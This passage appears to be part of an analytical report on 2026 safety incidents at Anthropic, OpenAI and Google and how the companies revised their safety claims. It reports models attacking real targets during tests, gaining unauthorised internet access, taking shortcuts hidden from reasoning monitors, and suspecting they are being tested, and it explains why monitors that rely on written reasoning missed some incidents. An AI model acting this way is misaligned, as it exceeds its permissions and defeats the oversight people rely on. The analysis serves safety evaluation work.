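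The other two models had different problems. An internal research model checked whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong answer, then realised its mistake and stopped. But when the researchers reran the test, it carried on in most of the repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It was much less likely to go ahead when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

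Anthropic now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The correction took 41 days. The company says it had kept its first analysis short to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a reasonable choice, but it could have published the facts in July and left the explanation open. The strict rule would have required this, because nobody had yet tested the second step.

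The failure of that explanation also cast doubt on Anthropic's pre-release tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so the company added one. In its summary of the assessment, Anthropic does not say which conclusions of earlier audits it would now state less firmly, but it does say that the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences of known faults can be.

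The new tests have the weakness that A3 is meant to rule out. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the result cannot show whether they would stop if the target were real.

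Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught two of the three main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. This miss was a direct effect of the failure of A2, because the monitors relied on the same written reasoning that had misled the July investigators. The investigators and these monitors therefore could not be counted as two independent checks.

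The first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which models had also had internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic identified in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

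That is much better evidence than the first search, but weaker than the totals make it look. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known incidents about one time in sixteen. Claude was also reviewing transcripts written by other Claude models. If it accepts the same excuses they do, a larger search will not help.

The faulty connection may also have affected capability scores. All four incidents happened in tests from the same partner, of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before release. A model that spends hours attacking a real company is not solving the exercise, so its score may understate its skill. Anyone using those scores as evidence for a claim like G1 should check whether they include runs with the faulty connection.

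### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's new controls failed about a month after it announced them. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company disclosed this on 25 September and said it had paused training of its most advanced models.

This was a rebutting defeater for OpenAI's published claim of 18 August that it designed its network controls so that no single compromise would let a model reach the internet without permission. OpenAI had since relied on controls of this kind in two decisions. It restarted its largest run on 28 August because the new security requirements were in place, and on 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

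OpenAI stopped the activity that depended most directly on the failed control. According to Kahn, it halted all use of its most capable models in research until it had closed the gap, confirmed the fix and tested the system for other weaknesses. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), though press reports of the resumption date from 24 October. The 11-day figure suggests that the halt began on 20 September, the day of the incident. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, which would mean a slower reaction and a pause of about six days.

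The conditions for restarting concerned the system, and none required OpenAI to reconsider its judgement of 1 September, which covered unauthorised actions by the model during development as well as after release. The people who approved the restart in August had also believed that the research environment was secure, and three weeks later they turned out to be wrong. Their mistake is a reason to check their other approvals from the same period, even if the particular fault could not recur. There is a fair argument that the fault itself did not require OpenAI to reconsider the judgement, because customers use Astra behind different safeguards and a faulty network setting in a research cluster is weak evidence about those.

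OpenAI published its draft guidelines for safety cases during this pause, so the pause cannot test whether the company follows them. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, so later pauses may test this.

### When the reasoning itself was the evidence

The September failure was easy to recognise because a model reached something it should not have been able to reach, but a failure of A2 may make every visible measure look better. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

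Judged by the first figure alone, the model seemed to be becoming more honest. But a monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed about 11 in every 100 before the change and 36 afterwards. In M's case, the same accident would make E4 look stronger while weakening the monitor that produces it.

The effect on each claim about that model would depend on how Google obtained the evidence for it. Any count of bad behaviour based on reading the model's reasoning would now be too low. An estimate of how often the model knew it was cheating would also be too low, because reviewers usually infer knowledge from what the model writes. A test that compares the finished work with the instructions would be unaffected. Google separately reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when given the opportunity. That result concerns the model's actions, so it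 depends on written reasoning only if the testers used the reasoning to decide what counted as sabotage or to rule out that the model had recognised the test.

Google cites the accident as a reason for its existing rule against penalising what models write in their reasoning. The rule protects later models, but it does not restore the evidence for a model already trained with such penalties. A company with such a model would have to retrain it or find evidence that does not rely on its reasoning.

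### A low rating for a model that suspects tests

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 is the clearest case of a company keeping a claim while acknowledging doubt about its evidence. Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

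A model's suspicion that it is being tested is an undercutting defeater. It leaves open how well the low figure reflects the model's behavior in ordinary work, but it does not show that A3 is false, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. As an illustration, if the same share applied to 1,000 runs of Anthropic's test, the model would have misbehaved in 31 runs and voiced no suspicion in 40. If the misbehaviour were spread evenly, the rate in runs without suspicion would still be about 3 per cent. If all 31 failures were among those 40 runs, it would be 78 per cent. Nothing suggests that the true rate is near 78 per cent, but the overall average is compatible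 with both figures. Reporting runs with and without suspicion separately would narrow the range, but only if the model writes down its suspicions when it has them.

The September investigation gave mixed evidence on how much a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation affects its behavior. Mythos 5 often said that its surroundings were simulated, but it behaved much the same when there were clearer signs that they were real. If Mythos 5.2 is similar, its suspicions may have little effect on what it does, and the tests would be more informative than they seem. Anthropic would need to repeat the experiment on Mythos 5.2 to find out.

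### The responses compared

The table sets these responses beside the four views. Most companies combined more than one, so the last column gives the closest match.

| Case | Assumption in doubt | What the company stopped or changed | What happened to its claims | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model for long tasks, July | Tests catch the failures that occur in internal use | Paused access; wrote new tests | It acknowledged that the tests had missed failures | Investigate |
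| OpenAI's Astra, August | Models in training are below Critical | Paused some Astra work; held its largest run until 28 August | It rated Astra Critical after 26 days; older models kept their ratings | Follow a policy |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, July to September | Tests are isolated; written reasoning shows what a model believes | Strengthened test environments and monitoring; paused some training | It withdrew its first explanation after 41 days | Investigate |
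| OpenAI's research environment, September | Network controls keep models off the internet | Paused training, reportedly for 11 days | It admitted a gap; the judgement that Astra was fit for release stood | Follow a policy |
| Google's training run, October | Written reasoning shows which shortcuts a model takes | Kept its rule against penalising reasoning | It did not accept the apparent improvement as real | Investigate |
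| Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, November | The model behaves the same when it suspects a test | Rated the risk low | It kept the rating and warned that behaviour was harder to predict | Discount |

No company withdrew every claim that depended on the failed assumption and kept those claims withdrawn until someone repaired the argument. OpenAI came closest with Astra, when it acted on a doubt it had not yet confirmed. But it was following a policy that linked one rating to one set of safeguards, and it left claims outside the policy, such as the ratings of older models, unchanged.

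The two cases under "follow a policy" also differ. In August, OpenAI had a threshold, written long before, that specified roughly what to do. In September, the company stated its conditions for restarting only after the failure, when it already knew what it would lose from a long pause. The conditions were sensible, but stating them that late gave up part of the advantage of choosing a rule in advance.

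Anthropic's correction in September is the best example of a revised claim. The company identified the statement it was withdrawing, named the assumption behind it and described the experiments that had changed its view. Someone who had used the July account to argue that Claude was well disposed would know exactly what to remove. OpenAI's second pause is the clearest example of a company repairing a system without revising an older claim. OpenAI announced that a control had failed, but readers had to work out for themselves that the decisions of 28 August and 1 September had relied on controls of the same kind.

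The claim "Our research models cannot reach the internet" became false on 20 September and may have become true again on 1 October. A company that has fixed the fault can fairly keep the claim unchanged. But the fix does not remove the evidence that the company's checks missed the fault, so confidence in any claim about how well it checks its controls should stay lower until those checks have a better record.

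Both companies also made a claim that was probably accurate but covered the wrong setting. OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The incidents happened in research and testing, where those safeguards were switched off or did not apply. The companies had relied mainly on isolation in those settings, and evidence about released products could not make up for the failure of that isolation.

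These cases are also the ones that companies chose to publish or that outsiders had already noticed. Anthropic's January incident was discovered only after about seven months, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator the company had asked to investigate. Their agreement gives METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. METR can therefore ask which decisions relied on the July explanation before Anthropic withdrew it.
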